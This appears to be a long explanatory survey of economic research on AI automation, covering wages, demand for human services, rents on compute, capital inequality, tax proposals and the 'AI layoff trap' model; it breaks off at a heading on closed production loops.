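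Imas also cites broader evidence. In 1900, about 40% of American workers were in farming, compared with less than 2% today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things. A 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which Imas cites, attributes more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for categories such as education, entertainment and eating out.

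He also ran experiments in which people bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. This suggests that using AI makes a product feel less exclusive, although preferences about art may not extend to services such as haircuts or tax advice.

### How large could this sector be?

Imas says that the more relational categories of work already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Their jobs include many tasks that customers might happily leave to machines. A patient may want a doctor to deliver a diagnosis but not mind if a machine fills in the insurance forms. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to tell these tasks apart, and that they should survey how much extra people would pay to have a human do each one.

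Trammell expects the sector's share of the economy to stay small because machines will also make new things to buy. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that once people had enough yurts, yogurt and horses, they would spend the rest of their income on singers. In fact, inventors created many other products, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. For the same reason, people in a richer future may not spend the way rich households do today. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, but thinks it will remain substantial, at least in rich countries.

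Pay could still be high even if wages were a small share of total income, as in Restrepo's model. If wages are 60% of income today and the economy grows a hundredfold, workers as a group earn more than they do now as long as their share stays above 0.6%.

These workers also need customers. Patel points out that only people want human baristas. Firms run by machines would not hire them for human company, and people would spend part of their own money on machine-made goods. Suppose the owners of machines receive $1,000 and spend it all, 20% of it on human services. If the workers who provide them also spend 20% of their income on one another's services, they earn $250 in total. But if the owners reinvest 90% of their income and spend the rest the same way, the workers earn only $25. With many people competing for so little spending, pay could be very low.

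Trammell thinks the owners who reinvest most could end up with most of the wealth, so their tastes would matter more than everyone else's. Imas replies that people usually accumulate wealth partly to be admired, and that if the return on capital fell, the rich would spend more and invest less.

Tastes could also change, and people who grow up with AI therapists may come to prefer them. Imas suggests that evolution favours people who want human company, since they are more likely to find a partner, but he does not treat this as a prediction. Evolution would also be slow compared with technological change.

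*The task is not the job*, a 2026 reply to Imas, argues that organisations will keep more people in work than customers' tastes will. Employers buy bundles of tasks that are often expensive to separate. For example, online booking took over the routine work of travel agents, whose employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. Those who remained moved into planning complicated trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Firms also need managers whom others can sue, fire or blame. The essay accepts that AI could gain this legal and social standing, and Trammell expects such barriers to be temporary. The barriers are therefore more reason to expect a slow transition than to expect human work to survive full automation.

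The main positions depend on different assumptions:

| Position | Compute | Land and other fixed inputs | Tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: well-paid work can survive | Stays scarce, and its best uses gain value at least as fast as it replaces human hours | AI does not price people out of land and energy, or governments prevent it | Buyers need not prefer people |
| Barnett: wages eventually fall below subsistence | AI workers multiply enormously | Essential inputs stay scarce, and technology eventually stops making up for this | Too few buyers insist on people to keep wages up |
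| Imas: relational work remains substantial | Can become abundant | Their owners do not absorb nearly all income, or they spend much of it on human services | Richer buyers keep wanting human providers |
| Trammell: the share spent on human work becomes negligible | Abundant enough to make many new products | Need not be scarce | New machine-made products keep attracting spending |

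## Where does the income go when automated firms compete?

If wages shrink to a small part of national income, the rest can go to buyers as lower prices, to firms as profit, or to the owners of machines, compute and land as returns and rent. The split depends largely on how firms compete and on what stays scarce.

### Who keeps a cost saving

Suppose Tarn and many rival firms sell chargers. With human workers, a charger costs $10 to make, including an ordinary return on capital, so it sells for $10. Tarn automates first and cuts its cost to $4. It charges $9.99, takes customers from its rivals and keeps $5.99 on each charger. On a million chargers a year, that is almost $6 million of extra profit.

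Then a rival automates too and charges $9. Tarn cuts its price to $8, other firms join in, and the price falls to $4, where it stops because nobody can stay in business below that. Buyers now keep the whole $6. Tarn's extra profit is gone, but the firm cannot return to its old methods because it would lose $6 on every charger.

This happens only if every firm can get the machines. Suppose the $4 includes $1 for compute, and there is only enough compute to make 600,000 of the million chargers. Firms with human workers make the other 400,000, so the price stays at $10. An automated firm would pay up to $7 for the compute needed to make one charger, and bidding among automated firms drives the price of that compute up to $7. Its total cost is then $3 + $7 = $10, so it earns no extra profit, and the owners of compute collect $6 of rent on each charger it makes.

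Compute can also be scarce when no firm employs people. If drug companies would pay $5 for the compute needed to make one charger, charger makers must pay $5 too, and a charger costs $8.

| Situation | Price | Maker's extra profit | Rent to compute owners | Buyer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms use people | $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only Tarn has automated | $9.99 | $5.99 | $0 | $0.01 |
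| All firms have automated, and compute is plentiful | $4 | $0 | $0 | $6 |
| Compute is enough for 60% of chargers | $10 | $0 | $6 per automated charger | $0 |
| Other industries would pay $5 for the compute | $8 | $0 | $4 | $2 |

Rent attracts new supply, so if anyone could provide more compute at $1 per charger, firms would build more data centres until the rent disappeared. If a shortage of electricity prevented this, much of the rent would move to the owners of power plants. Charger makers can therefore compete fiercely while others in the supply chain make large fortunes.

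### What could keep profits high

AI developers pay for training before they sell anything. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and each task then costs $1 to run. A developer that sells ten billion tasks has an average cost of $2 per task. If two developers split that market equally, each has an average cost of $3. If they competed the price down to $1, neither would recover its training costs, so the market may support only a few developers. At a price of $3, neither makes an excess profit. But if one drove out the other and kept charging $3 for the same ten billion tasks, it would make an excess profit of $1 per task.

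Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, describe further barriers. Nvidia dominates advanced chips, a few companies supply the general-purpose models that other products rely on, and established software companies control data and operating systems that newcomers need. A single bottleneck can keep final prices high even if every other stage is competitive. But open models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading developers can charge, as do fast imitators such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

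Automation makes a successful firm easier to copy. A company run by people must find and train new managers whenever it opens a plant in another city, while a company run by software could manage a hundred new plants at once, with the same skill in each. If no other firm has the software, the company can expand into one market after another. If rivals can reproduce the software, they match the company's costs and its extra profit disappears, unless the firms collude to keep prices up. If all the firms rent the software from one supplier, that supplier can take much of the gain.

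### When one company supplies the AI

Athey and Scott Morton model a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms in one sector adopt the AI and no longer need unskilled workers. Those workers crowd into the other sector, where each extra worker adds less output, so their wages fall. The monopolist can charge each firm an access fee and a usage fee on each unit it produces.

Firms pay for AI only while human labour would cost more. If a charger made by people cost $10 before automation, it might cost $9 after rivals dismiss their workers and wages fall. The AI supplier can then raise its usage fee until an automated charger also costs $9. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopoly supplier typically charges the most that firms will accept.

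In standard models, more expensive machines help displaced workers because firms hire some of them back. In this model, a firm either uses AI or does not, so a higher fee restores no jobs unless it makes firms abandon AI. Otherwise, it only makes the products more expensive. Displaced workers can therefore lose from both lower pay and higher prices.

With no access fee, the effect on average living standards is:

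new ÷ old living standards = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)ᵅ × (new income ÷ old income)

Suppose α, the share of spending that goes to the automated sector, is 0.5, and the crowding of workers cuts national income by 10%. Costs and income are measured relative to prices in the other sector. If competition lowers the unit cost to buyers from $10 to $4, living standards rise by 42%, since √(10/4) × 0.9 ≈ 1.42. If a monopolist with the same technology keeps that cost at $9, living standards fall by 5%.

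An access fee does damage differently, by reducing the number of firms that a given amount of spending can support. If a firm has fixed costs of $1 million, an access fee of another $1 million halves that number, which leaves buyers with less choice. If a government caps only one of the two fees, the supplier may raise the other.

These losses depend on the fees leaving the country. If local shareholders received the money and spent it, national income would fall less. Automation in the model is also only partial, since people still do all the work in one sector. And Athey and Scott Morton accept that limiting an AI supplier's profits too much could weaken its incentive to develop better AI.

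### How better machines can make later generations poorer

Even if competition removes all extra profit, the owners of machines still earn an ordinary return. If competition cuts the price of a charger from $10 to $4, a person with no wage and no machines still cannot buy one. Income therefore depends heavily on who owns the machines, and most people can acquire capital only by saving from their wages.

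Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, show how this can make better robots harmful. In such models, people work and save when young, then live on their savings when old. Suppose everyone saves half their wages, and robots raise the total return on savings from 20% to 60%:

| Generation | Wage | Spending when young | Savings | Spending when old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
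| Retires before robots arrive | $100 | $50 | $50 | $60 |
| Retires just after robots arrive | $100 | $50 | $50 | $80 |
| Starts work after robots arrive | $70 | $35 | $35 | $56 |

The middle generation does best because it earned good wages and then high returns. But it put its savings into robots instead of tools for workers, so the next generation earns less when young. High returns do not make up for that generation's smaller savings, so it is also poorer when old. It invests $35 instead of $50, which leaves fewer machines for the generation after it. Sachs and colleagues find that total output, and even the output of the robots, can fall after a generation.

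Durable software can have a similar effect. Programmers earn well while firms build up their stock of code, but the code stays useful for years, so later programmers may find less work and save less.

This decline is not inevitable. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds it more likely when people save little, when buyers readily switch to goods that robots can make, and when workers depend heavily on traditional tools. Small improvements in robots can make people poorer, while large ones eventually make them richer. A government could also tax the retirees who benefit and give the money to the young, so that every generation gains.

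The growth models with full automation gave a more optimistic result because people in them saved part of all their income, including income from machines. In this model, the old spend everything and the young save only from wages. If owners reinvested their returns and left the machines to their children, capital could keep growing, but children whose parents owned nothing would have no way to catch up.

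### Inequality when capital replaces labour

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, examine an economy where the rich do reinvest. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines have so far needed workers. Extra machines therefore brought diminishing returns and raised wages, and capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Once machines no longer need workers, adding more of them stops having these effects, and capital's share rises toward 100%.

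Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise above 0.75, because poorer people tend to own capital that should benefit less from automation. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to the production of chips or robots. Company shares should benefit far more, but the wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares held by households, while the bottom half own 1%. Many AI companies are also private, so small investors cannot buy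 their shares directly. Private firms have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%.

Differences in saving and returns then compound. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 12.5% a year and reinvests 80% of the return, so its wealth grows by 10% a year. Another has $100,000, earns 8% and reinvests half the return, so its wealth grows by 4%. After 50 years, the first family has about $1.2 billion and the second about $710,000. The second family is about seven times as rich as it was, but the ratio between the two fortunes has grown from 100 to 1 to about 1,650 to 1.

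Poor countries could face the same problem. They have been able to catch up by importing machines and production methods that make their workers more productive. If machines do not need workers, a large workforce no longer attracts investment, and each country's relative income depends mainly on the capital it starts with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only a small part of world income.

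### Would capital really take everything?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts it would approach 100%. For the share to get that high while people still earn something, capital must keep growing forever. This requires that one more machine always earn enough to cover its loss of value and to persuade somebody to save instead of spend. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, largely because newer hardware makes it obsolete, and that savers might require another 3%. A new machine would then have to earn 33% a year no matter how many machines already existed. If a shortage of land pushed the return below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps with its share at 70% or 80%.

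This is a good reason to doubt the extreme result, but a capital share of 80% would still leave people who own nothing with little income. Old hardware loses value because new hardware produces more per dollar, which offsets part of the cost of obsolescence.

Another objection is that people might not remain the owners. The blogger Zvi points out in *Dos Capital* that if AI systems could own property and invest better than people, they would end up with nearly all the capital. He also doubts that property rights would survive if human owners had no economic or military power to defend them. He endorses a reply to Trammell and Patel by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Inequality among human owners would then hardly matter.

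Zvi also questions whether inequality would be a problem if everyone were rich. He would gladly accept a thousand times his current wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But he agrees that great wealth can turn into political power, and that people without capital or useful labour would not survive unless somebody gave them money.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel recommend a tax on capital that rises with wealth, ideally worldwide. It would slow growth if it led people to save less. In the earlier example of full automation, where a saving rate of 25% gave growth of 5% a year, a tax that reduced the saving rate to 20% would cut growth to 3%. After 50 years, output would be about 60% lower than without the tax.

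Owners could also invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its capital tax, so she sends all new investment to the other. She would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other after around a decade if the annual return is 5%, but after no more than a year if it is 100%. Faster growth therefore makes a national capital tax easier to escape, which is why Trammell and Patel want countries to coordinate.

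Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers, because people can avoid it by spending instead of saving. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means machines must earn 10% before tax. People then build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. This matters as long as people work alongside machines, but under full automation there would be few wages left to lose. A worker could also come out ahead if the payments funded by the tax were larger than the lost wages.

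Some taxes would do less harm. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances, because people seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves. Taxing land does not reduce the amount of land, but as long as natural resources receive only 5% of income, a tax on them cannot raise more than that. The rent on compute is harder to tax safely. The owner of an existing data centre would keep running it, but might not build another if they expected the tax to last.

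### Taxing consumption and AI systems

Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that governments today rely mainly on taxing wages and human consumption, and that AI could erode both. In the first of the two stages into which they divide the transition, AI displaces workers but people still consume much of what the economy produces, so consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue. A flat consumption tax takes the same share of spending whether people spend now or later, so it gives them no reason to save less. Trammell and Patel also see this advantage. But a billionaire who reinvests almost everything pays little until she spends it, so the tax does not spread ownership.

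A tax on all compute could slow the growth that is supposed to pay for transfers, because it would fall on productive investment as well as final services. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) draw this distinction in *The future of tax policy*. An AI tutor for a child is a final service, whereas software that helps Tarn build another factory is part of an investment.

In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it, for example to build more AI systems. Taxing human consumption may then raise too little revenue. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a natural resource such as a forest, where cutting less now leaves more to cut later. Suppose the systems are worth $1,000 and grow by 15% a year. If people took 15% each year, they would get $150 a year and the systems would never grow. If they took only 5% each year, the systems would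 be worth about $2,600 after ten years, and a 15% harvest would then yield about $390 a year. The best tax rate depends on how much people value income now compared with income later. The tax also works only if people can still collect it.

### Public ownership and transfers

A state could own capital instead of taxing it. Trammell and Patel note that even if the state owned everything, it would not have to plan production. AI-run firms could still compete, respond to prices and try new products, while citizens received the returns in cash. The danger is that whoever controlled the state would control the whole economy. Spreading power is presumably the main reason, for Trammell and Patel, to keep private ownership.

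Korinek and Lockwood also assess more limited proposals, including sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, and windfall clauses, under which AI companies promise to share exceptionally large profits. A fund's income would depend on what it owned. In the example with scarce compute, a fund with shares only in charger makers would receive an ordinary return and miss all the rent. To capture that rent, it would also have to own chips, power plants and land. A windfall clause would similarly fail if competition eliminated the signing company's profits and the gains went to its suppliers.

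Trammell and Patel also consider rules on how fast people may spend their wealth. If citizens received capital and could sell it, some would spend it all, and without wages they and their heirs could never rebuild it. A maximum spending rate would prevent this, but it would also restrict what people could do with their own money. A minimum spending rate for the rich would slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

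Transfers could be cheap if the economy grew enough. If output increased a hundredfold, a tax of 1% of output would raise as much as everyone's entire income today. But wages may collapse long before then. If output had only doubled by that point, giving everyone half of today's average income would take 25% of output. Korinek and Lockwood also warn that tax revenue could shrink just when people need redistribution most.

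## Can firms automate away their own customers?

If every firm replaces workers with machines, the lost wages could reduce sales for all of them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which competing firms automate so much that workers and owners both end up poorer than they could have been, even though every firm foresees this. The paper is a preprint, although some press reports call it peer reviewed. The first version dates from March 2026, and a June version adds important qualifications.

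The model mainly describes partial automation, because firms choose how many workers to replace.

### How the trap works

Suppose seven identical firms make everyday goods such as food and clothes. Each job consists of one task, which a worker or a machine can do equally well. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the wage at 1 in their illustrations. The table multiplies their money values by $100:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
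|---|---|---|
| w | Daily wage for a task | $100 |
| c | Daily cost of a machine that does the task | $30 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on the seven firms' goods | 0.5 |
| η | Share of a lost wage that a displaced worker recovers, for example through a new job or state support | 0.3 |
| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| k | How quickly the cost of fitting in machines rises | $100 |

Replacing one worker saves the firm s = w − c = $70. The worker recovers $30 of her wage, so she also loses $70. She would have spent half of that on the seven firms' goods, so the firms together lose ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = $35 of sales. In the basic model, owners spend none of their extra profit on these goods.

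All seven firms produce the same amount and sell it at the same price, so each receives one seventh of total sales. The firm that dismissed the worker therefore loses only ℓ/N = $5, and its rivals lose the other $30.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Fitting a machine into the next task costs k times the share of tasks already automated, which is $10 at 10% and $50 at 50%. A firm stops when this cost uses up the gain from one more machine. If a is the share of tasks it has automated, this happens when s − ℓ/N − ka = 0, so the firm chooses:

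a = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (70 − 5)/100 = 65%

If the seven firms acted together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales:

a = (s − ℓ)/k = (70 − 35)/100 = 35%

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, or 30 percentage points. The formulas apply as long as the results lie between 0% and 100%.

| Per job and day | No automation | Firms act together | Firms compete |
|---|---|---|---|
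| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Gain in profit | $0 | $6.13 | $1.63 |
| Average worker income | $100 | $75.50 | $54.50 |

Competition leaves owners with about a quarter of the profit gain they could have had. It leaves workers, including those displaced, with 28% less income on average.

### Why firms do not hold back

Suppose all seven firms agree to automate only 35% of tasks. This table shows how one firm's profit per job compares with its profit before automation:

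| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$6.13 | −$2.88 |
| This firm automates 65% | +$10.63 | +$1.63 |

The firm earns $4.50 more by automating 65%, whatever its rivals do, which makes this choice what economists call a dominant strategy. Layoffs at other firms reduce this firm's sales, but they do not change what it gains by replacing its own next worker. The firm therefore still automates 65% even if it foresees the lost sales or has promised to hold back, unless someone can enforce the promise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily check how much their rivals have automated.

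A monopolist would automate 35%, because all the lost sales would be its own. Two competing firms would each automate 52.5%, and with a very large number of firms, each would automate almost 70%. More competition therefore makes the problem worse. But output is fixed in the basic model, whereas a real monopolist could produce less and charge more, so this is not a general argument for monopoly.

The gap depends on how much workers buy from the firms. If the seven firms made battery packs, like Tarn, and workers spent 1% of their income on them, a layoff would cost the firms only 70 cents in sales. They would automate 69.9% of tasks if they competed and 69.3% if they acted together. Workers could spend half their income on the firms' goods only if the firms made up a large part of the economy. An agreement among battery makers would achieve little, because other industries would lose most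 of the sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model therefore understates the problem.

### When automation is a prisoner's dilemma

If the firms in the example could choose only 35% or 65%, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone has a dominant strategy but everyone would be better off if nobody followed it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the term for a more extreme case, in which integrating machines costs nothing (k = 0) and each firm automates either everything or nothing.

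A firm then automates everything if its saving s is larger than its own lost sales, ℓ/N. This reduces the firms' profits only if s is also smaller than ℓ, the sales they all lose together. In the example, a machine saves $70 and reduces the firms' combined sales by $35, so without integration costs they would earn more by automating everything, even if they acted together.

A machine that costs $80 would create the dilemma. It saves $20, so a firm that automates alone gains $20 − $5 = $15 per job. But when all seven firms automate, each loses $35 − $20 = $15 per job. With the other values unchanged, the dilemma arises only if the machine costs between $65 and $95, which is $5 to $35 less than a worker.

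If machines are cheap enough, the gap disappears even when integration has a cost. Once s is at least k + ℓ, firms automate every task whether they compete or act together. The trap therefore occurs only during the transition to full automation, after which the remaining problem is that workers have lost their wages.

### Taxes, basic income and other remedies

A Pigouvian tax charges people for the costs their decisions impose on others. Each layoff costs rival firms $30 of sales, so the tax is $30 a day for each automated task. A firm then automates (70 − 30 − 5)/100 = 35% of its tasks, the same share as if all the firms acted together.

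The tax raises $10.50 per job. If the government keeps the money, firms earn less than they did before automation. If it pays every firm an equal share, regardless of how much each has automated, they earn the full $6.13. It could also give the money to displaced workers, who would spend some of it on the firms' goods. Each layoff would then reduce sales by less, so a tax of $21 would be enough, and the best joint choice would rise to 45.5%.

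A universal basic income does not change how much firms automate in this model. It increases every firm's sales, but by the same amount whether the firm automates 35% or 65%. A tax on profits does not change how much they automate either. With a 30% tax, a firm keeps 70% of its profit at any level of automation, so the level that earns the most before tax still earns the most after it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider retraining, profit sharing and agreements among firms. In the example, their formulas give:

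| Policy | Firms automate | Best joint choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income of any amount | 65% | 35% |
| Profit tax at any rate below 100% | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining, so that displaced workers recover 60% of their wages | 67% | 50% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms act together | 50% for these four, 65% for the others | 35% |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

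Retraining narrows the gap because it makes layoffs less harmful, although firms automate slightly more. If displaced workers found jobs that paid better than their old ones, each layoff would increase total sales. Competing firms would then automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

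The result for basic income depends on everyone receiving the same payment. A payment only to displaced workers would raise the share of wages they recover, as retraining does. When machines are so cheap that automating everything maximises total profit, a tax on automation has no excess automation to correct. Basic income becomes more useful in that case, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend one funded by taxing profits.

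An automation tax would be hard to apply. The government would have to measure how many tasks each firm had automated, and firms could move the work to countries without the tax.

### Lower wages and lower prices

The basic model keeps the wage at $100, but dismissed workers would compete for the remaining jobs. If this pushed the wage down to $50, a machine would save only $20, and competing firms would automate 17.5% of tasks instead of 65%. However, average worker income would be about $44, down from $54.50 at the $100 wage. Flexible wages can therefore reduce excessive automation while making workers poorer.

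The basic model also keeps output fixed, since a machine produces exactly as much as the worker it replaces. When households spend less, firms still sell everything they produce, but at a lower price. The price of one job's daily output is $12.25 lower at 35% automation than before automation, and $22.75 lower at 65%.

Buyers gain from these lower prices, but the paper's welfare measure adds up only profits and workers' money income. Counting the buyers' gain changes the comparison between 35% and 65% automation:

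| Group | Change per job when automation rises from 35% to 65% |
|---|---|
| Owners, through profit | −$4.50 |
| Buyers, through lower prices | +$10.50 |
| Workers, through income | −$21.00 |
| Total | −$15.00 |

Owners and buyers together gain $6. The total falls only because displaced workers lose more income than that. The total includes no value for their free time, but the main harm still seems to be lasting income loss rather than lost sales, which matter less.

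Workers are also buyers. Those who keep their jobs earn the same wage and pay less for goods, so they gain. Displaced workers lose far more income than they save through lower prices.

The omission matters more if machines produce more than people. A firm that automates more than its rivals then takes some of their customers, which gives it another reason to automate. When all seven firms do this, each again has one seventh of sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. They find that the effect widens the gap, but accept that their measure understates the benefit of the extra goods. They do not claim that better AI reduces total welfare.

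### Where the owners' savings go

Owners who do not spend their extra profit on everyday goods can still lend or invest it. In the earlier example, moving $100 from a welder to a rich shareholder cut consumption by $50. If firms borrow the extra $50 of savings to build factories, total spending stays the same, although some of it shifts from cafés to builders.

Suppose firms want to borrow only $20 at the current interest rate. The rate then falls, making more investment worthwhile. If firms borrow another $10 for each percentage point the rate falls, a three-point fall adds $30 of borrowing and closes the gap.

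This may not work if the interest rate is already near zero, because people would rather hold cash than lend at a loss. If the rate starts at 1% and can fall by only one point, $20 of spending is still missing. Firms would then produce less and lay off more workers, unless the government borrowed the $20 and spent it.

In Appendix A of the June version, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that if interest rates and credit work freely, the lost demand moves elsewhere and does not justify an automation tax. They give several reasons why this might not happen:

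- Rich owners already have the everyday goods they want, so they may buy luxuries or financial assets instead. A clothing factory cannot quickly start making yachts.
- Interest rates may be too close to zero to fall far enough.
- Displaced workers may never recover their former income, and banks may not lend to them on the strength of what they hope to earn after retraining. A lower interest rate is then little help.

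A shift in spending towards luxuries could reduce clothing firms' sales, but the whole economy would not necessarily lose demand, because buying a yacht also provides income for the people who build it. Workers' lasting losses are a good reason to support their incomes, though not necessarily to tax automation. The case for an economy-wide shortage of spending is clearest when interest rates are near zero.

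The model itself has only one period and no interest rate, so it cannot answer the question. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat the appendix as an argument for the result's robustness and are working on a fuller model. Building AI also uses savings. *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026) put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP. While investment stays high, interest rates are less likely to fall to zero.

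### A model with saving and ownership

*The Demand Externality of Automation* (Bayraktar, 2026) builds on the layoff trap but lets households save and own capital. Wages and returns adjust until all markets clear. Households differ in skill and wealth, and they cannot fully insure themselves against losing income.

Bayraktar compares two scenarios with an economy that has no automation. The figures are in the model's own units, and the automation index measures how intensively firms automate, not the share of jobs lost.

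| | No automation | Pessimistic scenario | Optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation index | 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Capital | 2.54 | 2.04 | 4.14 |
| Total consumption | 1.25 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| Pay of a low-skilled worker | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Pay of a high-skilled worker | 1.12 | 1.59 | 2.12 |

In the optimistic scenario, automation raises productivity more, displaces less low-skilled work and makes less existing equipment obsolete. Yet low-skilled people with little wealth consume 17% less than they would without automation. Total demand can therefore grow while the poorest workers become worse off.

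The pessimistic result comes from the combined assumptions that automation reduces the amount of work that goes into production, makes equipment lose value about three times as fast, and moves people from high-skilled to low-skilled jobs. When Bayraktar instead assumed that automation helps people move into high-skilled jobs, consumption was 1.16 rather than 0.61 at the same level of automation.

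Bayraktar warns against attributing the pessimistic result to weak demand alone. Total output falls in that scenario, and everything firms produce is still used. The model therefore supports concern about poor workers more than the idea that firms run out of customers.

It also shows how much the right policy depends on the scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, a government that weighted consumption and low-skilled pay as Bayraktar does would prefer no automation. In the optimistic one, a tax high enough to stop automation would cut total consumption from 1.47 to 1.25.

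### The Citrini scenario

James van Geelen and Alap Shah told investors a similar story in February 2026. Their essay, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, was published by van Geelen's firm, Citrini Research, and is written as a memo from June 2028. OODA Loop reprints the preface under the same title, and it describes the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction".

The story starts with a boom. Firms replace white-collar workers with AI, so profits and share prices rise. They spend the profits on more compute, which lets them replace more workers. A passage in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes fast output growth alongside a collapse in real wage growth. Commentators in the story call the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

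*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the essay's scenario, which ends with unemployment at 10.2% and a 38% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. In this scenario, workers who once had high salaries default on their mortgages. Software companies default on their loans because customers use AI to write their own programs.

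The essay contributed to a fall in share prices, according to the Kent Clark Center, an economics research centre. The centre asked finance experts whether an AI productivity boom within five years would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% of the experts were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. The question was about share prices, so the answers are only weak evidence about unemployment or total demand. Anil Kashyap, one of the centre's economists, objected that large organisations could not change as quickly as the scenario assumes.

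Several economists replied that the story leaves out falling prices. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues that it covers the income workers lose but not what happens when their services become cheaper. If AI cuts the price of a legal contract from $1,000 to $200, the client has another $800 to spend. Krugman makes the same point in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* and cannot think of a case in which technological disruption caused this kind of crisis. He notes that the technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended. The economist Brad DeLong, quoted by the journalist Josh Barro, calls the argument "a conjuring trick".

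Flight, of the trading firm Citadel Securities, offers another reply, arguing that owners reinvest, distribute, pay tax on or spend their profits. According to Lichtenberg, the firm claims that the scenario requires wages to collapse completely and owners to spend nothing. That claim is too strong, because demand can also fall if owners save more than others want to borrow. But it is hard to see where the money goes in the scenario. Firms spend their profits on compute, and that spending becomes income for chip makers, builders and power companies, so demand falls only if someone who receives the money stops spending.

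Flight also expects the spiral to slow as firms bid up the price of compute until people are cheaper for some tasks.

Smith, in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, thinks that AI probably will not crash the economy and that people know how to respond if it does. He also objects, as Westenberg reports in *Everything is (going to be) awesome*, that the Citrini post has no explicit economic model, so readers cannot see which assumptions produce the crisis. *The layoff trap* has an explicit model, but it does not include the mortgages and business loans on which the post's financial crash depends.

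Falling prices do not fully solve the problem of debt. If a displaced worker's income halves, cheaper legal advice does not reduce her mortgage payment. Defaults could also make banks lend less, just when the economy needs somebody to borrow the owners' savings. A crisis would therefore be more likely if layoffs were sudden and the workers had large debts.

Workers could also lose out for a long time without any crash. The economic historian Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who observed that British wages stagnated in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while output per person grew. Lichtenberg reports that Allen thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. These periods support the concern about workers' incomes, but they also show that an economy can keep growing while wages lag.

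Whether that could continue depends partly on whether the rich run out of things they want. Tyler Cowen, like Trammell, expects new products to keep people spending (*Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, Marginal Revolution, 2026). People might delay some purchases if they expected prices to fall, but Cowen thinks the new products would be too attractive to pass up. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers the opposite case, where income moves from workers who still want more to owners who already have enough. Spending could then collapse and the economy could shrink, however cheap its products became.

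## Can an economy grow without human customers?

If people stop buying, firms may still be able to sell to one another. A steelworks already sells to a shipyard, and the shipyard to a freight company, but today such chains end with a person, such as someone buying a sofa. In a closed production loop, firms' outputs are one another's inputs, with few or no sales to people. Such a loop could be physically possible but never form because nobody has a reason to pay for it.

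### Alexander's ascended economy

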